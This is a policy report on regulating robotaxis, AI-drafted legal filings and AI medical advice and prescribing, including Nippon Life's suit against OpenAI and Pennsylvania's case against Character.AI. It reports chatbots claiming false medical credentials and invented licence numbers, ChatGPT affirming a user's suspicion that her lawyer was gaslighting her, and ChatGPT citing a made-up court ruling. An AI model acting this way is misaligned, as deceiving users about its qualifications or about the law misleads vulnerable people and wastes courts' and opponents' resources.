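The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a single British permit for driverless passenger services. It replaces the separate rules for taxis, private-hire cars and buses, which were mostly written for vehicles with drivers. Each permit specifies the vehicles and area it covers and lasts at most five years. The government brought the scheme's start forward to spring 2026 so that companies could run pilots before the rest of the Act takes effect, which it expects in the second half of 2027.

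The national government needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, to permit a service that resembles a taxi or private-hire car. California's cities have no such veto. In 2025, San Francisco lost a court challenge to the CPUC's decision to let Waymo expand.

The Act also divides the driver's responsibilities in a way that suits privately owned cars. An authorised company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. The Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee trips with nobody in charge inside the car. An owner could send out an empty car without a driver's qualifications, but only if a licensed company was responsible for the trip. These rules are stricter than those in Texas, which does not require a licence for empty cars on private errands, but they give private owners a legal route to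 driverless trips that California has not yet created.

### Regulating a few fleets or millions of owners

Smith and Wansley argue that regulators should act while companies still own the cars. Fleet owners can follow complicated rules better than individuals can, and stricter rules meet less political resistance when they fall on a few companies than on tens of millions of motorists. About 92% of American households have a vehicle, so a tougher insurance minimum or automatic enforcement of traffic law can be unpopular. Smith and Wansley think this partly explains why governments already demand more insurance and more crash reports from robotaxi developers than from ordinary car owners. They warn that new rules will be harder to impose once self-driving cars are widespread, as cities found when they tried to regulate Uber.

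California's record supports the practical part of this argument. After the DMV suspended Cruise's permit in October 2023, the robotaxi company withdrew from the state. The 2026 freeway ban required an order to only one company. Some new duties would be very hard for an individual to meet. A California law described in IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) will let local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. A company can keep technicians nearby, but an owner at work across town might not know that the car has stopped.

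The political part is less certain. Stigler conjectured that a few large companies can lobby together more easily than scattered owners can. Regulators may get their rules accepted more easily when there are only a few companies, but those companies will also have more say over the rules.

Smith and Wansley's other concern is monopoly. Like a ride-hailing platform, a robotaxi company can offer shorter waits as it grows, and it spreads its costs over more trips, so a few companies may come to control much of local transport. Travellers who dislike Uber's or Lyft's prices can still drive or take a taxi or a bus. If robotaxis displaced those alternatives, the companies could raise fares with much less risk of losing riders. Smith and Wansley would keep entry open to new companies, ban contracts that lock people in, and give riders access to competing networks in one place. They would also require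 transparent fares that are the same for every rider.

Private ownership would do little to prevent a monopoly if the manufacturer decided which platform owners could use, even though thousands of people would each own part of the supply. An Uber driver can switch to Lyft at any time, but under the terms Tesla offered in November 2026, a Cybercab owner could not use the car on Lyft without Tesla's consent. Tesla would have the market power of a fleet company, while the owners paid for the cars and the insurance.

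A state could deal with safety and competition separately. It could make the manufacturer or platform responsible for the software, remote assistance and insurance, which an individual cannot provide. It could also bar the manufacturer from choosing which licensed platform an owner works with. Tesla could reasonably object that it should not be responsible for trips that another company arranges. One reply is that its software would still be driving on those trips, and the other platform could carry the insurance.

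## Legal advice and court papers written with AI

People in the United States can bring their own lawsuits without a licence, just as people in Texas can send their own self-driving cars on errands without one. The right to appear in federal court without a lawyer dates from the day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). A chatbot can now draft the lawsuit, and the person who files it is still representing themselves. It is less clear whether the company that runs the chatbot is practising law without a licence.

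### Why a friend or a company may not do it

In 1933, the Illinois Supreme Court defined practising law broadly, to cover preparing court papers and managing cases for clients, drafting legal documents of all kinds, and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) relies on that definition in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Under such a definition, people may argue their own cases, but a friend who drafts the same papers for them is practising law. The usual justification is that people who plead badly for themselves mainly harm themselves, while an incompetent helper loses somebody else's case. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent. It saw the licensing law as protection "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". But New Hampshire opened legal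 practice to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana opened it to every voter in 1851 (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

The ban on companies came later, after corporations began doing legal work such as preparing contracts in the late nineteenth century. They were much stronger competitors to lawyers than the occasional amateur. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917. The usual defence of such bans, as in medicine, is that outside owners would put profit before clients.

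Individuals can represent themselves in federal court, but a corporation can appear only through a lawyer, even if one person owns all of it. The owner of a one-person company may therefore file a personal lawsuit that a chatbot wrote, but needs a lawyer to conduct the company's case.

### Software before chatbots

Parsons Technology's Quicken Family Lawyer, the program at issue in Texas in 1999, asked users a series of questions, helped them choose from more than 100 legal forms and filled in the chosen one. The federal judge thought the program went further than a book of forms because it adapted documents to the customer and gave them an air of reliability. The packaging carried the name and picture of a Harvard law professor. Within months the Texas legislature passed its exemption for software that displays a disclaimer, and an appeals court then set the judgment aside.

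In 2008 the North Carolina State Bar told LegalZoom to stop selling its documents in the state. LegalZoom sued, arguing that its software only wrote down customers' answers, as a clerk might. In 2015 it also brought an antitrust suit, after the US Supreme Court had ruled that a state board run by practising dentists could be liable under antitrust law for driving out unlicensed competitors. The parties settled that year. A 2016 state law requires a lawyer licensed in North Carolina to review every template, and it forbids the provider to disclaim its warranties or limit what customers can recover. A company with 200 templates can pay a lawyer to read them all, but a chatbot writes a new document each time, so there is no fixed set to review.

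Florida was stricter with a service that left the legal work to lawyers. Drivers sent TIKD a photograph of their traffic ticket and paid a fixed price. TIKD then hired a licensed lawyer to contest the ticket and paid the fine if the driver lost. In 2021 the Florida Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that this was unauthorized practice of law. The court reasoned that TIKD, which was run by a non-lawyer, advertised legal services and controlled how the public bought them without the training or professional duty to ensure their quality. California had done nearly the opposite with ride-hailing by licensing the platform and letting unlicensed drivers work under it.

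DoNotPay called its chatbot the "world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output was as good as a lawyer's. The commission's order of February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and barred it from claiming without evidence that the product performed like a human lawyer. A false advertising case like this one does not reach an equally bad chatbot that is advertised modestly. But false advertising is easier to prove than unauthorized practice, since the regulator only has to show that the company made the claim without testing it.

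### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

All four disputes concerned services built for legal tasks, but ChatGPT is a general product. Nippon Life, an insurer whose opponent used ChatGPT in court, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The account that follows is the insurer's.

Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer after it stopped paying her long-term disability benefits. They settled in January 2024. She gave up all claims about the policy in exchange for a payment, and the court dismissed the case permanently.

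A year later, Dela Torre told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the settlement, and he replied that she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The chatbot answered that he was, and she dismissed her lawyers. ChatGPT then drafted a motion under a federal rule that lets a judge reopen a finished case for reasons such as fraud or new evidence. The motion argued that her lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page.

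The judge refused to reopen the lawsuit in February 2025, finding that a change of mind was not a reason to do so. By then Dela Torre had started another case against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. The insurer counts nearly 90 filings across the two cases and attributes them all to ChatGPT, partly because some contain the same scales-of-justice icons that the chatbot puts in its answers.

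One filing relied on *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina on an arbitration clause. No such decision exists at the place cited. When the insurer's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case, it described the same invented ruling. The real *Carr v. Gateway* is a 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision, also about arbitration. The chatbot seems to have attached a real name to a false court, date and holding, the kind of error a layperson would find hard to catch.

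The insurer makes three legal claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew of a valid contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it, which caused a loss.
- **Abuse of process.** Dela Torre used court procedures to punish the insurer, and OpenAI helped her.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a licence.

The plaintiff is seeking $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The order would affect far more people than the money, because if advising one user counts as practising law, OpenAI would have to stop giving such advice to everyone in the state.

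In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judges in her cases could decide whether her arguments were proper. OpenAI also argued that a program that predicts words cannot know about a contract or intend to break it.

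The argument about intent mostly concerns the first two claims. The insurer replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, monitors conversations and chose how to train the model. It also cited OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in which the company described its own agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it can give any.

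Under the insurer's theory, OpenAI knows whatever a user types because it scans conversations for abuse. An AI company could then reduce its liability by scanning less. A court could avoid this problem by requiring the insurer to prove that an employee or safety system had flagged Dela Torre's conversations.

Abuse of process may be the easiest claim to decide under existing law, because a court could rule on it without settling whether a chatbot can practise law, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. But the insurer would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly took part.

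The third claim fits awkwardly with the statute the insurer chose. The Illinois Attorney Act, which dates from the nineteenth century, forbids any "person" to practise without a licence, so OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT isn't a person. Kalish regards the 1917 act, which the insurer did not plead, as the obvious alternative because it applies to corporations and OpenAI plainly runs one. Under that act, the question would be whether OpenAI provided legal services, and OpenAI could still compare ChatGPT to a book or a research tool.

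The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no court had yet ruled on whether ChatGPT practises law. Since 29 October 2025, about four months before the insurer sued, OpenAI's usage policies have barred people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. The insurer cites this as a sign that OpenAI could have acted earlier, though the policy restricts users and does not stop ChatGPT from answering legal questions.

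### How many court papers AI writes

Shah and Levy, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, checked federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, for AI-written text. They drew 200 at random from a public archive of court records for each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. Kalish writes that two studies found AI-flagged text in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, but that figure comes from Shah and Levy's sample, which also included complaints by lawyers.

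Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write one. False positives are therefore a smaller source of uncertainty than the sample size. The 18% figure comes from 36 of 200 complaints, which is consistent with a true share of about 13% to 24%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors can wrongly flag the writing of people whose first language is not English, and can miss AI text that has been paraphrased. It also objects that nobody had benchmarked Pangram on legal documents. The 800 older complaints largely address that objection for lawyers' prose, but less so for people representing themselves, who filed relatively few of the cases in the archive. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, 18% understates the share of all complaints written with AI.

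For people without lawyers, the better source is *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a University of Miami study of 12,842 complaints in civil rights and similar federal cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on whether its sentences were unusually even in length, how often it used words typical of chatbots, and how varied its vocabulary was. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT existed, so he subtracted the share that would have been flagged then. That left 13.9% of complaints not on a standard court form, averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release. A looser cut-off gives 15.4% and a stricter one 10.3%.

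Neither study shows that AI caused more people to sue. The number of federal civil cases in which a party had no lawyer averaged about 23,000 a year until 2022 and reached 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year. Shah and Levy found that nearly all the growth was in plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. This counts against household debt, which Georgetown Law suggests as another cause, because people who fall behind on bills and can't afford a lawyer would be defendants. Georgetown Law also notes that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025. That explanation is harder to dismiss, since the cuts may have left more people to sue for themselves.

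### How AI-assisted litigants fare

People whose complaints look AI-written do no better in court, and on some measures they do worse. In Cohen-Sasson's data, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints in cases that had ended, against 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, but the first figure is only three wins in 47 cases.

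This doesn't show that chatbots harm their users, because a chatbot may encourage people to file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped. The papers could then be better even though the cases are weaker. Nearly four in five of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the data before, compared with seven in ten of the others. That is evidence against a few habitual litigants filing most of the flagged complaints.

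Shah and Levy looked at all federal cases in which a party had no lawyer, whether or not AI wrote the papers, and found that outcomes barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days, the share that judges dismissed rose from about 60% to 63% and the share that settled from 20% to 23%, while wins stayed under 1%. This is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's result, because just over a sixth of the finished cases in that comparison were flagged, and a gap of 7.5 points in a sixth of cases moves the overall rate by little more than one point.

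False citations are a separate problem, and lawyers have it too. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined two New York lawyers who had filed decisions that ChatGPT invented. TechRound's *AI gave everyone a lawyer now the courts are drowning* reports that at least 24 people without lawyers have paid fines over their use of AI since the second half of 2023. In March 2026, a federal judge in Illinois fined a plaintiff $1,500 for citing invented cases.

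Two dozen fines among tens of thousands of lawsuits a year don't show how common the problem is, because judges fine only the errors they notice and choose to punish. Even a low error rate adds up in papers that cite a lot of law. If 1% of a chatbot's citations are false, a 5,000-word complaint with the citation density typical of flagged complaints, about 30 citations, has a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation. The opponent has to check all 30 to find out whether any are false.

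### Some help or none

The case for letting people use chatbots in court is that they often have no other help. Georgetown Law objects to calling these litigants a burden when they have turned to the one form of help they can afford. According to Shah and Levy, the number of cases without a lawyer that settled within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by the spring of 2025. Dismissals by judges rose from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. A settlement doesn't prove that the claim was good, because the defendant may have settled to avoid the cost of fighting on.

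These cases have also added to courts' workload. The typical federal court now has 158% more docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) in the first 180 days of these cases than before ChatGPT. About two-thirds of that growth comes from the number of cases, which has nearly doubled, and the rest from activity within each case, which is up 38%. Activity has also risen 23% in cases with lawyers on both sides, so people without lawyers account for only part of the increase. Cases are not taking longer to finish, which suggests that judges have absorbed the extra work so far. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026), judges and legal experts are worried about the length and complexity of AI-written filings as well as their number.

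AI-written filings also cost the opposing party money. Nippon Life says it spent about $300,000 answering close to 90 filings, or somewhat more than $3,000 each, while Dela Torre could produce another for almost nothing. This weakens the old reason for leaving self-representation alone, which was that when a motion took a layperson a week to write, the effort limited how much trouble one person could cause others. Judges can still order a persistent litigant to ask permission before filing anything more, and they can do so without deciding how the law should classify a chatbot.

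The argument for access is probably strongest for people sued in state and local courts, which neither study covers. Both looked at federal courts, where filing costs $405 and almost all the growth came from people who chose to sue. State and local courts handle over 90% of civil cases, and many of the people there without lawyers are defendants in debt or eviction cases. They include the people that Upsolve's volunteers hoped to advise. Large debt collectors count on many of these defendants never answering, because the collector then wins by default. Even a mediocre AI-drafted answer is likely to be better than none, and it puts little burden on the side that started the case.

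Cohen-Sasson found that, as the number of cases rose, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers whose court fees were waived because they could not pay fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. This is one sign that the new plaintiffs are not the poorest. Chatbots may be most useful to people who have a grievance and some money but not enough to hire a lawyer.

### Garfield AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that does the same kind of work using AI. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm, also known as Garfield AI, with Daniel Long, a physicist. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A polite reminder to the debtor costs £2, and a document such as a claim form costs £50.

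The software writes the letters and court papers, but the firm and named solicitors are accountable for all of them. Young planned to check every document at first and later only a sample. The firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other, and the client has to approve each step before it happens. The regulator was concerned that the software might invent cases, so the firm does not let it propose case law. That restriction is workable in debt collection, where most claims depend on an invoice and a date, but it would severely limit a service that argued about discrimination or custody.

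Garfield needed authorisation because it conducts litigation for its clients. English law reserves that and a few other activities, such as speaking for a client in court, to authorised people. Anyone may give legal advice on most subjects, free or for a fee. Rosa could therefore have legally told her neighbours what was wrong with their eviction notices, but she could not have conducted their cases. Most American states reserve far more legal work, and their ownership bans would stop a non-lawyer such as Long from owning part of a law firm, although Arizona and Utah have loosened theirs.

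Garfield's licence protects its clients, who are creditors. A £2 reminder makes it worthwhile to pursue debts that nobody would have paid a solicitor to collect. Some recipients will owe the money, but others will have a good reason not to pay and no lawyer to put that reason in writing.

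## Medical advice, therapy and prescriptions from AI

People may file their own lawsuits and treat their own illnesses, but they may not write their own prescriptions. How easily a chatbot can substitute for a doctor therefore depends heavily on whether it is giving information, making a diagnosis or prescribing a drug.

### Information, diagnosis and prescribing

Suppose Sam is worried about his blood pressure and asks a chatbot what lisinopril, a common drug for it, does. The answer is health information, which anyone may publish. He then types in a week of readings and asks whether he needs treatment. A person in California who answered that question would be diagnosing or treating him, and would need a medical licence even if they charged nothing. Finally, Sam asks the chatbot to send a prescription for lisinopril to his pharmacy.

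Health information is as hard to separate from diagnosis as legal information is from legal advice. The law firm Cooley contrasts a chatbot that gives generic tips on stress with one that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis or treatment. A general-purpose chatbot may do both in one conversation, because users describe their symptoms to it.

Limits on prescribing are easier to enforce because the patient needs someone else's cooperation. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and a pharmacist cannot lawfully dispense a prescription drug without an order from one. The freedom to look after oneself doesn't remove this requirement, so even someone who has taken the same dose for ten years needs a new order when the old one runs out. An unlicensed person running a medical version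 of Rosa's website could give out hundreds of diagnoses before any official noticed, but could not get a pharmacist or other gatekeeper to release one bottle of lisinopril.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with characters played by a language model. An investigator for Pennsylvania's Department of State opened a free account there, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed a degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

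The state sued the site's owner, Character Technologies, on 1 May 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Emilie had interacted with users about 45,500 times by mid-April. The state wants the court to bar the company from practising medicine unlawfully, and the statute does not require proof that anyone was hurt.

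The state may not have to prove that the chatbot diagnosed anyone either. Cooley notes that Pennsylvania also forbids people to claim to practise medicine, use a medical title, or otherwise present themselves as authorised to practise. The false licence number bears directly on those bans. This makes the case simpler than Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, in which the insurer has to show that ChatGPT's answers amounted to legal practice.

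The company replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. This defence has some merit. An actor who plays a doctor on stage isn't practising medicine, because the audience knows it is a play, and a profile that tells users they are the patient sounds like role-play. But when the investigator asked directly about the licence, the chatbot gave specific, invented credentials, which a depressed user might well believe. Cooley also warns that a disclaimer can count against a company as evidence that it knew the law, and advises companies to build the limits into the model.

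It is harder to say who was practising. The company describes its characters as user-made, and users have created more than 18 million of them, but the state did not identify who made Emilie. If it was an ordinary user, that person may have written only a name and a short description, perhaps for fun, and may not have known about any of the later conversations. Prosecuting that user would remove only one of the site's millions of characters.

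The case against the company is stronger because its model composed the replies. Nothing in the complaint suggests that a user typed the licence number. Character Technologies looks more like Uber than Airbnb under the test of control that the EU Court of Justice applied to both. The job title in the profile is closer to a host's listing on Airbnb. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) treats the company's duty to police what users create as an open question. A court could hold the company responsible for what its model tells people without holding it responsible for every profile.

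Other companies have the same problem. Reporters for the news organisation Spotlight PA got chatbots on five other sites to give false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). Where a site had no ready-made doctor, a reporter created one by writing a description. Those cases are weaker evidence of deception, because someone who invents a doctor and then asks for its licence number has little reason to believe the answer.

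Legislators have begun to ban AI from posing as a licensed professional. Delaware now forbids any "nonhuman entity" to use titles such as doctor or registered nurse, or to hold a medical licence. A bill introduced in Congress in March 2026 would bar companies from implying that a chatbot is licensed in medicine, law, finance or several other fields, and would let the people affected sue. These rules are fairly easy to enforce, because an investigator can ask the chatbot whether it has a licence, but they don't cover bad advice from a chatbot that admits to being software.

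### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that forbids any individual, corporation or other entity to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions by itself or talk to clients in their place. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Because the law names corporations, OpenAI cannot argue that it falls outside the law, as it can under the state's older statute on lawyers, which covers only a "person".

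By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Utah instead regulates them under a 2025 law that requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI and limits what the company may do with users' personal information.

Supporters of a ban can point to Emilie, since a person in crisis is poorly placed to judge whether a confident reply is any good. A ban also stops clinics and insurers from replacing therapists with cheap software. But it works best against companies that advertise therapy, which are also the ones a regulator could most easily inspect. Someone who would have used their products can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot, with no therapist supervising that conversation either.

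The bans may also face challenges under the free-speech reasoning in *Chiles v. Salazar*, since chatbot therapy consists entirely of words. Illinois could reply, as New York can about legal advice, that its law restricts who may offer therapy, not which views they express.

### Wellness apps and medical devices

States license people, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products. Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. To judge that intent, the FDA can look beyond the maker's description to the software's design, advertising and output.

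In 2016 Congress exempted some software from FDA regulation. One exemption covers general wellness, such as an app that encourages exercise or better sleep. Another covers decision support for health professionals, if they can check the basis of each recommendation for themselves. In January 2026 the FDA issued looser guidance on both. Among other changes, it does not intend to regulate some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation. It had previously expected a list of options.

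The exemption for decision support does not cover software that advises patients. A program may be exempt from regulation if it suggests lisinopril to Sam's doctor, who can check the reasoning, but it may be a device that needs the FDA's permission if it makes the same suggestion to Sam. A company whose chatbot serves the public therefore has to rely on the wellness exemption, which does not cover diagnosis.

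The FDA has mostly left chatbots alone. Cooley thinks this reflects timing and limited resources more than a lack of legal power, and notes that state attorneys general have brought most of the cases so far.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can suspend particular state rules for one company for up to a year at a time, an arrangement the office calls a sandbox. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a human clinician has already written. The service opened in January 2026 and charges patients $4 a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

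A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The nearly 200 medicines it can renew still include some that can do serious harm, such as blood thinners.

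By early October 2026 Utah had also approved a bolder pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses mild acne from a questionnaire and photographs of the face, then issues a first prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Only adults qualify, and the AI must turn away anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. It can prescribe only approved creams and gels. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

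In each pilot, doctors check less as the number of cases grows:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals for chronic conditions | Renewals of psychiatric medicines | New acne treatments |
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
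| A doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | Benchmarks, plus the state's approval | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages for Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter checks at the start. Two doctors must independently approve each early prescription, and the AI must not have missed any case it should have refused. Doctronic originally needed 250 patients in total to leave the first stage. The state changed this to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, so good results with allergy tablets no longer count towards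 blood thinners. In July 2026 doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal.

The thresholds are good at catching common mistakes but poor at catching rare ones. If the AI makes a serious error in one renewal out of 500, there is about a 61% chance that 250 checks will include no such error, and about an 8% chance that 1,250 checks will include none. Once doctors review only a sample, they can still spot a pattern, but most of the affected patients get no protection. At that error rate, about 20 of every 10,000 monthly renewals would contain a serious error, and a 10% sample would find about two of them, after the patients already had the drugs.

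In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects mainly to this shrinking role for doctors, warning that human review becomes occasional where it used to be continuous. Utah responds that a serious incident would immediately bring back full review. This safeguard limits the damage from a fault somebody notices, such as a dangerous drug interaction that puts a patient in hospital, but does less to protect a patient who stays for years on a drug that no longer works.

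### Whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription from Doctronic's AI in Utah goes out under the name and licence of a human doctor who works for the company, so the pharmacist receives what looks legally like an ordinary order. The state did not give the AI itself a licence.

The doctor named on an AI prescription renewal may have had nothing to do with the case. In the signed text of Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The threat of losing a licence, which gives a regulator most of its power over doctors, therefore hardly applies to these prescriptions, although the state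 tells patients on its FAQ page that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged.

Patients have to rely on liability for protection. They can still sue for malpractice, and companies must carry insurance that covers AI errors or show that they can pay claims themselves. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for physical or medical harm. The arrangement resembles California's permit for ride-hailing platforms, in that a company is responsible for work that others used to do under their own licences. It requires a company that can afford insurance, so an individual with a medical chatbot could not realistically use it.

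Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether federal law lets software prescribe at all. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had approached the FDA. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That is enough for a pilot to go ahead, but a later administration could decide to intervene.

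### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and on 20 April 2026 it asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that every renewal calls for clinical judgement, since a doctor has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

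The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also told the board it should have adopted its letter in a public meeting. The board has since set up a working group that meets with the AI office to discuss new proposals.

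Allensworth's criticism of licensing boards applies here. Doctors have an obvious interest in who may renew prescriptions, and a board with a veto might have blocked the pilot to protect that interest. But the board's members know things about prescribing that the office's staff do not. Utah could easily have consulted them beforehand without giving them a veto, which is roughly what it does now.

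In discussing renewals, the board describes good practice, while Doctronic argues that doctors often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions could be more thorough than the care it replaces. But a doctor who knows the patient may have a reason for not asking. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot, which would give the AI some of what such a doctor would know.

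The early results are reassuring but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, the risk to the patient was at most minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found some weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious. In the slides, officials also asked for help with about 40 new proposals.

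### People using chatbots on their own

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use one that no state supervises. The best-known trial of how well they do, by Andrew Bean and co-authors at the University of Oxford, is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

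When the models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people without a chatbot. Many users left out important details, and when the chatbot mentioned the right condition among several others, users often failed to pick it out. Simulated patients did not reproduce these failures, so a company that tests its chatbot only with other software could easily miss them.

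All three models are far out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to what a person could do with a chatbot in late 2026. Participants struggled partly because they had to decide which facts mattered. A model that asks good follow-up questions should remove some of that burden, but this would need testing with real people.

The Utah pilots avoid part of this problem. The software asks a fixed set of questions, reads the label on the bottle and makes the decision itself, so the patient doesn't have to interpret a list of possible conditions. But agreement between the AI and doctors is an incomplete test. If Sam forgets to mention a supplement that reacts badly with his medicine, a doctor reviewing only his answers will probably agree with the AI, and both will be wrong. Following up with patients some months later would be a better check.

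### Errors, delays and the shortage of doctors

Bad advice can do the most harm when it persuades someone not to seek care. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). One lawsuit can't establish how often this happens. People whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time have no reason to sue, so court records make chatbots look worse than they are.

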